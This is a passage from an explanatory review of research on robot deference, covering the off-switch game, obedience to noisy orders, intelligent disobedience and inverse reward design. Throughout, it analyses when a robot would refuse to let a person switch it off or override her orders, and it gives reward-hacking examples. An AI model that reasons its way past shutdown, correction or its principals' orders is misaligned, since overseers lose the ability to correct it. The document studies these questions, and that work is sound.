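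Neth also questions whether advanced systems would satisfy the conditions of Good's theorem. One condition is that the agent maximises expected utility. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, sometimes prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead them. Designers might want such agents for other reasons. The theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would presumably assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Even a small probability of this makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

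These points count against a guarantee that R will always defer. They don't show that refusals would be common, and Neth grants that R might still defer most of the time. ​

Mistakes by H seem to merit more attention, because everyone makes them.

### When H makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 to H with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that H makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. R's options have these values:

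- Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).
- Waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

If p is at least one half, acting is at least as good as switching off, so R waits only if 10(p − e) exceeds 10(2p − 1), which simplifies to e < 1 − p. R's own best guess would be wrong with probability 1 − p, so R defers only if H errs less often than that. At p = 0.6, R waits if H's error rate is below 40%. At p = 0.95, the error rate must be below 5%, so R acts without waiting for an H who is right nine times out of ten.

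The constant error rate makes this example simpler than the paper's model, where H is noisily rational. With β = 3.4, for instance, she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but only about 0.3% of the time when it is worth +20 or −20. If people make mistakes in this way, R has more reason to defer on important decisions than on minor ones.

For such an H, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for Δ, on the assumption that R's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². This is Theorem 2:

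Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

C is the event that H corrects R by overruling its best guess. If μ is positive, R's best guess is to act, and H corrects it by switching it off. If μ is negative, she corrects it by letting it go ahead. The second term, |μ|Pr(C), would be R's expected loss if those corrections were random.

The first term is the benefit of H's knowledge. The slope of π, written π′, is how much more likely H is to let R go ahead when the action is worth slightly more to her. Its average, E[π′], roughly measures how closely her decisions follow her interests. The variance σ² measures how much R has left to learn. If either is zero, the benefit is zero and R has no positive incentive to wait.

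The formula follows from the identity E[U·f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)], which holds when U is normally distributed. Setting f = π gives the value of waiting, μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Subtracting the value of the better alternative, which is μ or 0, leaves the two terms of the theorem.

Suppose μ = 1 and β = 1. If σ = 1, H overrules R about 30% of the time, and Δ = 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125. R doesn't wait, although it would gain 0.083 by waiting for a perfectly rational H. If σ = 3, H overrules R somewhat more often, but Δ = 0.991 − 0.387 = 0.604. R waits because the action has a good chance of being very good or very bad, and H rarely gets those cases wrong.

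For a noisily rational H, π′ equals π(1 − π)/β. This slope is low if β is large, because her decisions then depend little on U_a. It is also low if R can predict her decision with near certainty, because the decision then gives R little information.

The formula also applies when H makes consistent mistakes. In his slides, Hadfield-Menell considers an H who misjudges her own preferences and lets R go ahead only if U_a exceeds some threshold other than zero. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, R still gains 0.04 by waiting for an H whose threshold is 0.5. If her threshold is 1, she blocks half of R's proposals, most of them good ones, and R loses 0.10 by waiting.

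Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show why R should not always defer. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch". The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, so σ is small. The toddler would hardly understand a fault in the car's driving, let alone respond properly, so the slope of π is close to zero. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited capacity to reason.

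Most people would agree that the car should not let a toddler switch it off. But R would make the same calculation if it wrongly took a competent adult to be confused, or if it were wrongly confident in its plan. Δ depends on R's beliefs about itself and H, and the model has no separate rule that protects the switch when those beliefs are mistaken.

### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Theorem 2 requires a normally distributed belief, and the paper's discussion of it focuses on a noisily rational H, who chooses by a softmax rule. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues considered both assumptions unrealistic in most cases and tried to do without them. They also objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and H was not rational.

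They treated an H who errs as a rational player whose goals are sometimes reversed. With only two options, someone who picks the worse one behaves exactly like someone trying to minimise her own utility. Before the game starts, chance determines whether the action is good or bad and whether H is rational or "anti-rational". This gives four possible games, and R doesn't know which one it is in. The two players have the same goal if H is rational, but if she is anti-rational, whatever one gains the other loses.

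According to Wängberg and colleagues, R's best move depends on only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good for H
- g, its average value if it is good
- l, the average loss if it is bad
- r₊, the probability that H decides correctly if it is good
- r₋, the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad

Acting is worth pg − (1 − p)l, and waiting is worth p·r₊·g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)l. (The printed theorem has a misprint in the last term, which the proof gives correctly.) R therefore prefers acting to waiting if

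p(1 − r₊)g > (1 − p)r₋l.

The left side is the expected benefit that H would block by mistake, and the right side is the expected harm she would prevent. If g and l are both 10 and H errs at the same rate e in both cases, the inequality becomes e > 1 − p, as in the earlier example.

The result shows that the error rate R tolerates in H depends heavily on the stakes. If R is 90% confident and the stakes are +10 and −10, it tolerates an error rate of 10%. Rob is equally confident about the hotel but tolerates only 1.2%, because a good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5. A large possible loss has the opposite effect. If R is 95% sure that an action is worth 10 but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is worth −100, it defers to an H who errs up to 34% of the time, compared with 5% if the possible loss is only 10. A small chance of disaster therefore makes a robot easier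 to stop, provided that the robot's belief includes the disaster.

Wängberg and colleagues' five-number formula doesn't always hold, although they presented their result as covering arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error. The formula multiplies H's average accuracy by the average stakes, which is correct only if her accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and that H chooses at random when it is worth 1 but always recognises it as good when it is worth 19. Her average accuracy is 75% and the average gain is 10, so the formula values waiting, given that the action is good, at 7.5. The true figure is 9.75, because she makes mistakes only when the gain is small. A noisily rational H also errs more often when the stakes are small, so the formula undervalues waiting in her case too. The general expression for Δ avoids this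 problem because it uses the whole function π.

### What extra uncertainty costs

Since uncertainty makes R defer, a designer might try to make R as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this by modeling a designer who programs R for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how U_a varies across customers, and each customer gives R a noisy indication of their own U_a. The designer can make R more uncertain than it should be by programming it to overestimate the noise in that indication.

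The simulations used normal distributions for both the customers and the noise. In them, R was most valuable to customers when its uncertainty matched that of the true Bayesian posterior, the belief it would have reached by weighing the evidence correctly. Greater uncertainty made R more willing to wait but less valuable to them.

In the earlier example, a loss can arise if p is really 0.95 and H errs 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so a well-calibrated R acts. If the designer makes R believe that p is only 0.8, R tolerates an error rate of up to 20% and waits. The designer gains a robot that H can stop but loses 0.5 per decision. Some designers would gladly accept that loss, particularly if they doubted that p was really 0.95.

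The loss was greater when R had more actions to choose from. A robot that disregards what a customer tells it falls back on what the average customer wants, which is less likely to suit her when there are many options. She can reject a poor proposal, but in this game the only alternative is to switch R off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues inferred that it would be harder to create incentives for human oversight as AI systems made more complex decisions. They advised designers to represent R's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

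Neth argues that this requirement undermines much of the original appeal of the off-switch game. With a rational H, R waits whatever its prior is, so a designer who cannot write down the right reward function doesn't have to get the prior right either. Once H can make mistakes, or R can misunderstand her, whether R waits depends on the prior. Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior should not always defer to H's answer when it has good reason to doubt it, but points out that a robot with a strange prior would reason the same way. In another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that was confident enough in the plan, and doubted that people's answers would reflect their real preferences, would carry it out without asking. Neth expects the correct prior over human preferences to be about as hard to specify as the correct reward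 function.

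## Should robots be obedient?

The off-switch game takes R's belief about H's preferences as given. A real robot would have to form that belief by observing H and update it as it saw more. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how a robot's deference changes over a long series of orders, and how that change depends on the way the robot learns from the orders.

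### Orders instead of an off switch

The paper's model is called a supervision POMDP. At each step, H orders R to take an action, and R hears the order and then chooses its own action. The model is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, r, T, P₀, γ⟩, in which most symbols mean the same as in a CIRL game. There is only one action set, A, which contains both the actions H can order and the actions R can take. Only R's action affects the world or earns reward. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s, a), with weights θ.

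H's order in this model depends only on the current state and θ, so she isn't a player and doesn't teach R or repeat an order that R has just ignored. She also can't enforce her orders, and the model would treat an order to shut down like any other.

Milli and colleagues then simplified the model to a series of independent rounds. Each round presents a new set of actions, and nothing R does affects later rounds. R hears an order every round whether or not it obeys, so it never has to choose between earning reward and learning. This makes the analysis much easier, but it also means that a bad decision loses only one round's reward and R cannot do anything irreversible.

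They measured two things in each round:

- Obedience is the probability that R does what H ordered.
- The autonomy advantage is E[reward of R's action − reward of H's order], or how much better R does on average than a robot that always obeys.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so R can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

### What R gains by disobeying

The best possible R never does worse on average than a blindly obedient robot (Theorem 1). As in Good's theorem, this is because R receives the order before it acts and can still choose any action, including the one ordered. Because the rounds are independent, the best R picks the action with the highest reward at the mean of its belief about θ.

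The coffee and tea example from the first section shows where the advantage comes from. H prefers one of the drinks by 2, R initially thinks either preference is equally likely, and with β = 1 she orders the drink she prefers 88% of the time. R's best policy is to serve whichever drink she has ordered more often and to follow her latest order in a tie, so it obeys the first two orders. If she orders coffee twice and then tea, R is 88% sure that she prefers coffee, so it treats the third order as a slip and serves coffee. R serves the right drink 96% of the time by the third round and nearly 99% by the fifth, while an obedient robot stays at 88%.

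This serves H well if her preferences stay fixed, as they do in the model, but it is irritating if she likes coffee on most days and felt like tea today.

An IRL robot estimates θ from H's orders and acts on the estimate. If the estimate converges to the true θ, any such robot's gain eventually reaches the maximum possible (Theorem 2). In the example, that maximum is about 0.24 per round, which is the 12% of orders that are mistakes times the loss of 2 from each. Meanwhile, R's obedience falls to the probability that H's order is optimal. By then R follows an order only when it is optimal, and would take the same action without the order.

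A LessWrong post, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, connects this outcome to what Yudkowsky and others have called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned everything it can from people may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer to them. According to the post, this may be acceptable if the machine has learned their preferences perfectly. But a machine that is wrongly certain that someone loves vanilla ice cream won't revise that belief when the person asks for chocolate.

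If the human H is perfectly rational, the optimal robot R always obeys her (Theorem 3). All her orders, including the latest, are optimal under every value of her preference parameters θ that R still considers possible, so they are also optimal under the average of those values. If H is not perfectly rational, R will eventually disobey her, provided that R's prior includes the true θ and H's way of giving orders doesn't change over time.

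### Obeying the first order

Computing the mean of a belief over reward functions can take a great deal of computation in a complex environment. Two estimates take less. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes H's past orders most probable, and it uses no prior. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the θ that is most probable once the prior is included. Theorem 2 covers any of these methods whose estimate converges to the truth, so they differ in how R behaves early on, when it knows little. Milli and colleagues wanted R to err on the side of obedience at that stage.

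No IRL robot will follow an order that its model cannot justify. Suppose there are two features and three actions:

| Action | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1) | −(θ₁ + θ₂) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | θ₁ + θ₂ |

Action 3 is best if θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, action 1 is best if it is negative, and all three tie if it is zero. Action 2 is never better than both of the others, so an R that acts on its estimate of θ will not choose it, however often H orders it. Milli and colleagues call such an order dominated. In the off-switch game, being off was worth zero, and an action with features (0, 0) is worth zero whatever θ is. If action 2 were "switch yourself off", this R would never obey the order.

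If H is noisily rational and her first order is undominated, a maximum-likelihood R always follows it (Theorem 4). At least one θ makes the order optimal, and scaling up that θ makes the order more probable. The probability approaches 1 without reaching it, so there is no best estimate unless the designer caps the size of θ. With a high enough cap, the estimate makes H's order the best action, and R carries it out. Since no IRL robot follows a dominated order, a maximum-likelihood R obeys the first order whenever any IRL robot would.

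Robots that use a prior are not guaranteed to follow H's first order. If R starts out 95% sure that H prefers coffee and she first orders tea, its confidence that she prefers coffee falls only to 72%. The theoretically best R would therefore serve coffee. A maximum-likelihood R would serve tea, giving H the benefit of the doubt, as Milli and colleagues put it, but the theorem guarantees this only for the first order.

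"Should Robots be Obedient?" simulates a maximum-likelihood R with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, drawing θ and each action's features from standard normal distributions. Over 100 rounds, the autonomy advantage rose to its maximum while obedience fell to the probability that H's order was optimal, as the theory predicts. The paper also varies β from 1 to 10. R's autonomy eventually helped a more error-prone H more, because she made more mistakes for R to correct, but R took longer to learn from her noisier orders.

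### A wrong noise level and wrong features

All these results assume that R has a correct model of H. Milli and colleagues thought a robot's model of something as complicated as human preferences would almost certainly be wrong, and warned that the autonomy advantage could easily become "the rebellion regret".

A maximum-likelihood R chooses the same actions even if it is wrong about β, the amount of noise in H's orders (Theorem 5). The probability of an order depends only on θ/β, so if R assumes a β twice the true value, its estimate of θ also doubles. Doubling every weight in θ doesn't change how R ranks actions.

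The same error can change what the theoretically best R does, because β determines how much weight R gives an order relative to its prior. The R that was 95% sure of coffee serves coffee after one order for tea if it believes β is 1. If it believes β is 0.5, its belief in coffee falls to 26% and it serves tea. Milli and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer the approximation even where the exact method is feasible. They suggested it may also help explain why maximum-entropy IRL, which is maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1, works well in practice. The result covers only the amount of noise, not systematic mistakes by H.

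Errors in the features are more serious. Milli and colleagues kept the true number of features at 10 and varied the number in R's model, up to 20. With too many features, R was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage, because its model could represent the truth by giving the irrelevant features zero weight. With too few features, R was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning that H would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

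A missing feature can make R disobedient. For example, suppose a car has ten possible routes and its model of H contains only travel time. H also gets carsick, so she orders a fairly slow route with few bends. Depending on whether the car thinks she prefers less or more travel time, it will rate either the fastest or the slowest route best. It will therefore not follow an order to take any of the other eight, even if that is the first order H gives. More data doesn't help, because the car treats her concern about bends as random error and becomes more confident about a weight that leaves it out. Adding features lets R justify more orders, and Milli and colleagues concluded that a designer should err on the side of including too many.

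### Testing for missing features

A robot could also try to check for itself whether its model is missing something. By Theorem 4, a maximum-likelihood robot should obey nearly every first order, as long as dominated orders are rare. If it would often disobey a first order, its model is probably wrong.

The test begins with a burn-in period of B rounds in which R obeys every order. For each of these orders, R estimates θ from that order alone, as though it were the first, and checks whether it would have obeyed. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, R remains obedient. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of θ. With B = 10 and ε below 0.1, a single order that R would have disobeyed is enough to keep it obedient.

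In the simulations, an R that obeyed the first ten orders as a burn-in did better than the plain maximum-likelihood R when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. Obeying at first doesn't hurt the long-run performance of an R with a good model, because a finite number of obedient rounds doesn't affect what it eventually learns.

The test can fail to detect that R lacks a feature, however, because it checks only whether R can justify H's orders, not whether R has found her reasons. With enough features, R can justify any order. Three points in a plane are the corners of a triangle, and four points in space are the corners of a tetrahedron. In the same way, ten actions described by nine features are all corners (barring coincidences), and for each corner some θ makes that action the best. In the simulated setting, an R with nine of the ten features would therefore pass the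 test every time, even if the missing feature were the only one H cared about.

The test also ends after the burn-in, so R won't detect a feature that first matters on the eleventh order. The test depends on a property of the maximum-likelihood estimate, and Milli and colleagues did not know of a similarly simple check for the theoretically best R.

Dragan returned to the problem with other Berkeley colleagues, using a real robot arm, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018). They considered a person who pushes the arm away from her body while it carries a cup. If the push also brings the cup nearer the table, and the robot's model contains the distance to the table but not the distance to the person, the robot wrongly learns to stay low. To address this, they compared her push with the smallest push that would have produced the same change in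 the features in the robot's model. If she could have lowered the arm with much less effort by pushing straight down, she probably wanted something else, and the robot learns little or nothing from the correction.

This lets the robot judge each correction separately, whereas the burn-in test gives a single, permanent result. In data from 12 people, corrections to a feature in the robot's model scored significantly higher on this measure of efficiency than corrections to a feature missing from it. The robot avoids learning something false, although it does not discover what the person wanted.

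Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to full demonstrations and found cases where it failed. They asked people to move the cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a feature the robot's model again left out. From one starting position, some paths also happened to avoid a laptop on the table. The robot's model did include that feature, and the robot concluded with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues added that a robot can mistake a gap in its model for slight noise in people's behavior, especially if it has a rich set of hypotheses. This complicates the advice to include extra features, because gaps are rarely apparent in a model that can explain almost any order.

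### Selective disobedience

Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should aim in the long term for robots that decide intelligently which orders to follow. Until then, they thought it crucial that robots err on the side of obedience and tolerate errors in their models. The two recommendations depend on different assumptions about the robot's model of H. The theorems in favour of disobedience apply when that model is correct, and the simulations with missing features show what can happen when it isn't. Apart from the burn-in test, the paper gives no way to tell when a robot's model is good enough to move from one policy to the other.

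The long-term aim still has supporters. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should sometimes override instructions, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to step in front of a car. In her framework, the machine infers the person's goal and plan, then checks the plan against standing goals such as keeping the person safe. If they conflict, the machine can suggest an alternative or ask for clarification before refusing. She also describes machines with much more freedom, such as a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to remove explosives during a fire.

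The robot in Milli and colleagues' model knows nothing about the world that H doesn't, and gains its advantage by recognising her slips. The guide dog disobeys because it can see the car and its handler can't. Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model the dog's situation in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*. A leader proposes actions and can tell which of them reach the goal, but can't tell harmful actions from useless ones. The follower can, and it earns 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one or allowing a harmful one. Its best policy in a single round is to block only harmful actions.

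Over many rounds, this reward can give the follower a reason to keep the leader away from her goal. Hornig and Mirsky define a "safety trap" as a set of states from which no harmless action leads to the goal. A follower can keep earning reward there by blocking harmful proposals, so it would prefer the pair to end up in one. If any actions do lead to the goal, the leader can avoid this by insisting on them, because the follower loses reward each time it refuses. H has no such leverage in the supervision POMDP, where R loses reward for a refusal only if the refusal is mistaken. The analysis also assumes that the follower always recognises harm correctly, though Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes.

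*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) also supports selective disobedience, but holds that denying people "the last word" is irresponsible in at least some situations. It argues that people should be able to override some, but not all, of a machine's refusals. The supervision POMDP has no such override because R always acts last.

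## Inverse reward design

In the first three Berkeley papers, R learns what H wants from her actions and orders. Engineers usually tell a robot what they want by writing a reward function for it to maximise. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that R should also treat this function as evidence of what H wants, rather than its definition.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of an engineer, H, building a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot comes to a patch of lava. Her function doesn't penalise lava, and the shortest route goes through it. The function she wrote is the proxy reward, and the true reward, which she would have wanted the robot to optimise, includes a penalty for lava.

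This kind of failure, in which the designer leaves out something important, is called a negative side effect. Another kind is reward hacking, where a robot earns the proxy reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust might eject the dust and collect it again.

H's reward function worked well in the environments she had in mind when she wrote it. If R knows which environments those were, it can work out that a function with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

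### The designer's problem and its inverse

Singh and colleagues (2010) had already formalised the task of choosing a reward function. They were interested in agents with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a reward function that differs from the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same definition to a designer with limited abilities. A reward design problem is a tuple

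⟨θ, M̃, Θ̃, π(ξ | θ̃, M̃)⟩.

- θ is the true reward parameter. As before, it is a list of weights on features, so a trajectory ξ (a sequence of states and actions) with feature totals φ(ξ) is worth θ·φ(ξ).
- M̃ is the training environment, an MDP without a reward function.
- Θ̃ is the set of proxy rewards that H can choose from.
- π(ξ | θ̃, M̃) is the probability, according to H's model of the robot, that it follows trajectory ξ in M̃ when she gives it the proxy θ̃.

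H must choose a proxy θ̃ that makes the robot R earn a high true reward in the training environment M̃. In inverse reward design (IRD), R knows M̃, the available proxies, H's model of the robot and the proxy she chose. It must infer which reward in Θ, the set of possible true rewards, she had in mind.

To do this, R needs a model of how H chooses a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that she is more likely to choose a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in training, as judged by the true reward. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that optimises θ̃ in M̃. Then

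P(θ̃ | θ, M̃) = exp(β θ·φ̃) / Z(θ),

where θ·φ̃ is the true reward the robot earns in training and β measures how good H is at reward design. A larger β means fewer mistakes. R combines this probability with its prior over θ by Bayes' rule.

The formula uses the weights H wrote only through the behaviour they produce in training. Two proxies that lead to the same training behaviour are equally good evidence for any θ, even if one gives lava a weight of 0 and the other a weight of −10. This protects H when she forgets a feature, but it also discards information. If she had deliberately penalised lava without ever testing R near any, R would ignore the penalty.

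Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to how people interpret language. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. R similarly interprets the reward function H wrote by considering which others H could have written.

### Why the inference is expensive

The normalising constant Z(θ) sums exp(β θ·φ̃′) over every proxy θ̃′ that H could have chosen, where φ̃′ is the feature totals that θ̃′ produces. R can't leave it out, because it differs between candidate θs. Suppose H could write only two proxies, which lead to different routes in training, and β = 1. Under candidate A, both routes are worth 10. Under candidate B, the route her proxy produces is worth 5 and the other is worth 0. Without Z, A would look about 148 times as likely as B (e¹⁰ against e⁵) just because it values both routes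 highly. With Z, the probability of her choice is 0.5 under A and 0.993 under B, so her choice is evidence for B.

Z takes a lot of computation because R has to solve a planning problem for each proxy to find out how a robot would behave under it. Six features with ten possible weights each give a million proxies. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral that R can't compute exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

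One approximation is to draw a limited number of proxies at random, plan a route for each, and add up only those. "Inverse Reward Design" reports that it helped to include the behaviour optimal under the candidate θ itself in the sum.

The other approximation compares the robot's training behaviour with all possible trajectories instead of with the behaviour that other proxies would produce. With a uniform prior, this gives

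P(θ | θ̃) ∝ [exp(θ·φ̃) / ∫ exp(θ·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β.

The expression in brackets is the probability that maximum-entropy IRL, the algorithm from the CIRL experiment, assigns to a demonstration with feature totals φ̃. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing β such demonstrations. R therefore computes how a robot would behave in training if it took the proxy literally, then runs ordinary IRL as though H had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A higher β means that R treats H as better at reward design and uses more of these imaginary demonstrations.

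### Planning with an unknown weight

If the training environment contains no lava, every training trajectory has a lava total of zero. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero wherever it appears in the formula, including in Z, so the proxy gives R no direct evidence about it. If R's prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, R's belief about the lava weight does not change.

Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 and that R assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or +10. One route to the target takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, while another takes 8 steps and avoids lava.

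| Weight on lava | Short route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

If R maximises expected reward, it crosses the lava, just as a robot that took the proxy literally would. Only the mean of R's belief matters here, as with apprenticeship in the CIRL paper, and the mean weight on lava is 0. If R instead chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward, it takes the detour.

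R holds the same belief in both cases, so its caution comes partly from the planning rule, but it also depends on the belief. If the possible weights were −3, 0 and +3, the worst case for the short route would be −7, and even the worst-case planner would cross.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar example, in which a robot that has learned from demonstrations comes to a tile whose reward it doesn't know. The robot's mean estimate is 8.0 for going through the tile and 5.2 for going around, so it goes through if it uses the mean alone. If it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the value of going through falls to 2.7, and it goes around.

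The drawback of the worst-case rule is that R will avoid anything new, good or bad. If the unfamiliar cell were a pot of gold worth +10, R would still take the detour and end up with −8 instead of +6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and expected that R would do better to use its uncertainty to decide what to ask H. If R could ask about lava without losing reward, it would take the detour only if the weight were −10. Its expected reward, under its own belief, would then be (−8 − 4 + 6)/3 = −2, compared with −4 for the planner that uses the mean and −8 for the worst-case planner.

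### Worst compared with what?

Another difficulty with worst-case planning, described in an appendix to the paper, is that the result depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Subtracting the same feature totals from every option does not change the choice of a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can reverse a worst-case planner's decision.

In the lava example, R's choice depends on which route it uses as a baseline, even when its belief, the routes and the worst-case rule stay the same. If R scores each route by how much better it is than the safe route, the safe route scores 0 under every weight and the short route scores −6, 4 or 14. The short route's worst case is −6, so R takes the safe route. If R measures against the short route instead, the short route scores 0 and the safe route scores 6, −4 or −14. The safe route's worst case is now −14, so R crosses the lava.

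R therefore needs a sensible reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- With the initial state as zero, R tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about everything else.
- With the average feature totals from training as zero, R tends to fall back on behaviour like that in training.
- With a measure of all the reward available in the environment as zero, R looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every θ it considers possible.

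The training average worked best in their tests. They thought this was because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps that R could usually find a familiar kind of route. They also thought the right choice would depend on the situation.

They also had to decide whether R should assume a single worst θ for the whole trajectory or a separate one for each step. Suppose a route crosses one red cell and one blue cell, and R believes that one colour is worth +10 and the other −10 but doesn't know which. The worst case with a single θ is 0, because the two cells cancel out. The worst case with a separate θ for each step is −20, although no θ that R considers possible makes both cells bad.

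The step-by-step rule was nevertheless substantially more reliable. R represents its belief by a limited sample of possible values of θ. The whole-trajectory rule works well only if a single value in the sample assigns low reward to every kind of terrain, while the step-by-step rule can use a different value for each.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid world with four kinds of terrain: dirt, grass, lava and the target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The four conditions differed in what R could observe and how the proxy could fail.

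| Condition | What R observes in each cell | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training gives no information about the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | A list of 50 numbers that varies with the terrain | H fits her reward function to examples of dirt, grass and target only |
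| Classifier features | The output of a classifier that sorts cells into dirt, grass or target | The classifier has no category for lava |

In the reward-hacking condition, the sensors always agree during training. A reward function that relies on one sensor therefore produces the same training behaviour as one that relies on the other, so R can't tell which function H meant. If the proxy relies on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target, a robot that takes the proxy literally heads for the lava. A cautious IRD robot goes to a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

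In the two conditions without terrain indicators, the intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, the simulated designer fitted a linear function to 1,000 example cells. None of the examples contained lava, so the value the function gave it was essentially arbitrary.

The paper reports the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, but only in bar charts, with no percentages in the text. IRD with worst-case planning avoided lava in the side-effects condition and entered it less often than the literal robot in the reward-hacking condition. The results for raw observations were essentially the same, even though R had no indicator for lava.

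Classifier features were much harder for every method. A literal robot often finds at least one lava cell that the classifier has mistaken for the target. IRD also did worse because the classifier transforms the observations non-linearly before the robot plans with them. This makes it harder to work out what the training behaviour leaves uncertain.

These tests show that the method can prevent a failure caused by an omission, but not how much of the improvement comes from the inference. The main experiment compared a literal robot with robots that combined IRD and worst-case planning. It didn't include a robot that used IRD and planned with the mean reward, and in the worked example such a robot drives into the lava. The measure also ignores the drawbacks of caution, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

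The authors listed several other limits. R has to solve planning problems explicitly during inference, which is a bottleneck in complex environments. The rewards are linear, and IRD can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a function close to the true one. If R saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, for example, probably no linear function of those values would describe what H wants. The model also treats H's errors as independent and random, whereas real designers may repeat the same kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and studies with people to later work.

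### Asking about rewards she would not choose

R can infer from H's final proxy only which behaviour she considers best in training. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues showed in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) how R could learn more by asking her to compare suboptimal reward functions.

In one example, Alice is writing a reward function for a flight-booking program. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She begins by penalising only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program switches to a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one, and it later books one for her. Inverse reward design would treat her view of overnight flights as unknown, but it couldn't determine what that view is.

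The program could ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops, one that selects an overnight flight for $6 and one that selects a daytime flight for $8. Neither function is right, but if she chooses the one that selects the daytime flight, the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight. It updates its belief with the IRD formula after each answer. The normalising constant is now easy to compute because it covers only the few functions on offer.

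The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the designer's answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known. The subtraction rules out questions whose answers are unpredictable only because she would be guessing. Mindermann and colleagues also designed questions in which she sets the weights of one or a few features while the program fixes the rest.

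They tested the method on simulated flight choices and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. With small sets of reward functions, even randomly chosen ones, the method had lower regret in new environments than full IRD after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions for their information gain substantially improved the results. Questions about simple linear functions were also enough for the program to learn a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

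The answers came from a simulated human who followed the model the program assumed. The method also doesn't solve the lava problem. H judges each reward function by the behavior it produces in the training environment, so if there is no lava there, her answers can't show what she thinks of lava. Mindermann and colleagues suggested designing new training environments to fill such gaps. A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), builds on their method and adds risk aversion.

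### One environment at a time

Designers often find that a change to the reward function fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment and spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used IRD to avoid this. H writes a separate proxy for each training environment, and R treats each as a separate piece of evidence about the same θ:

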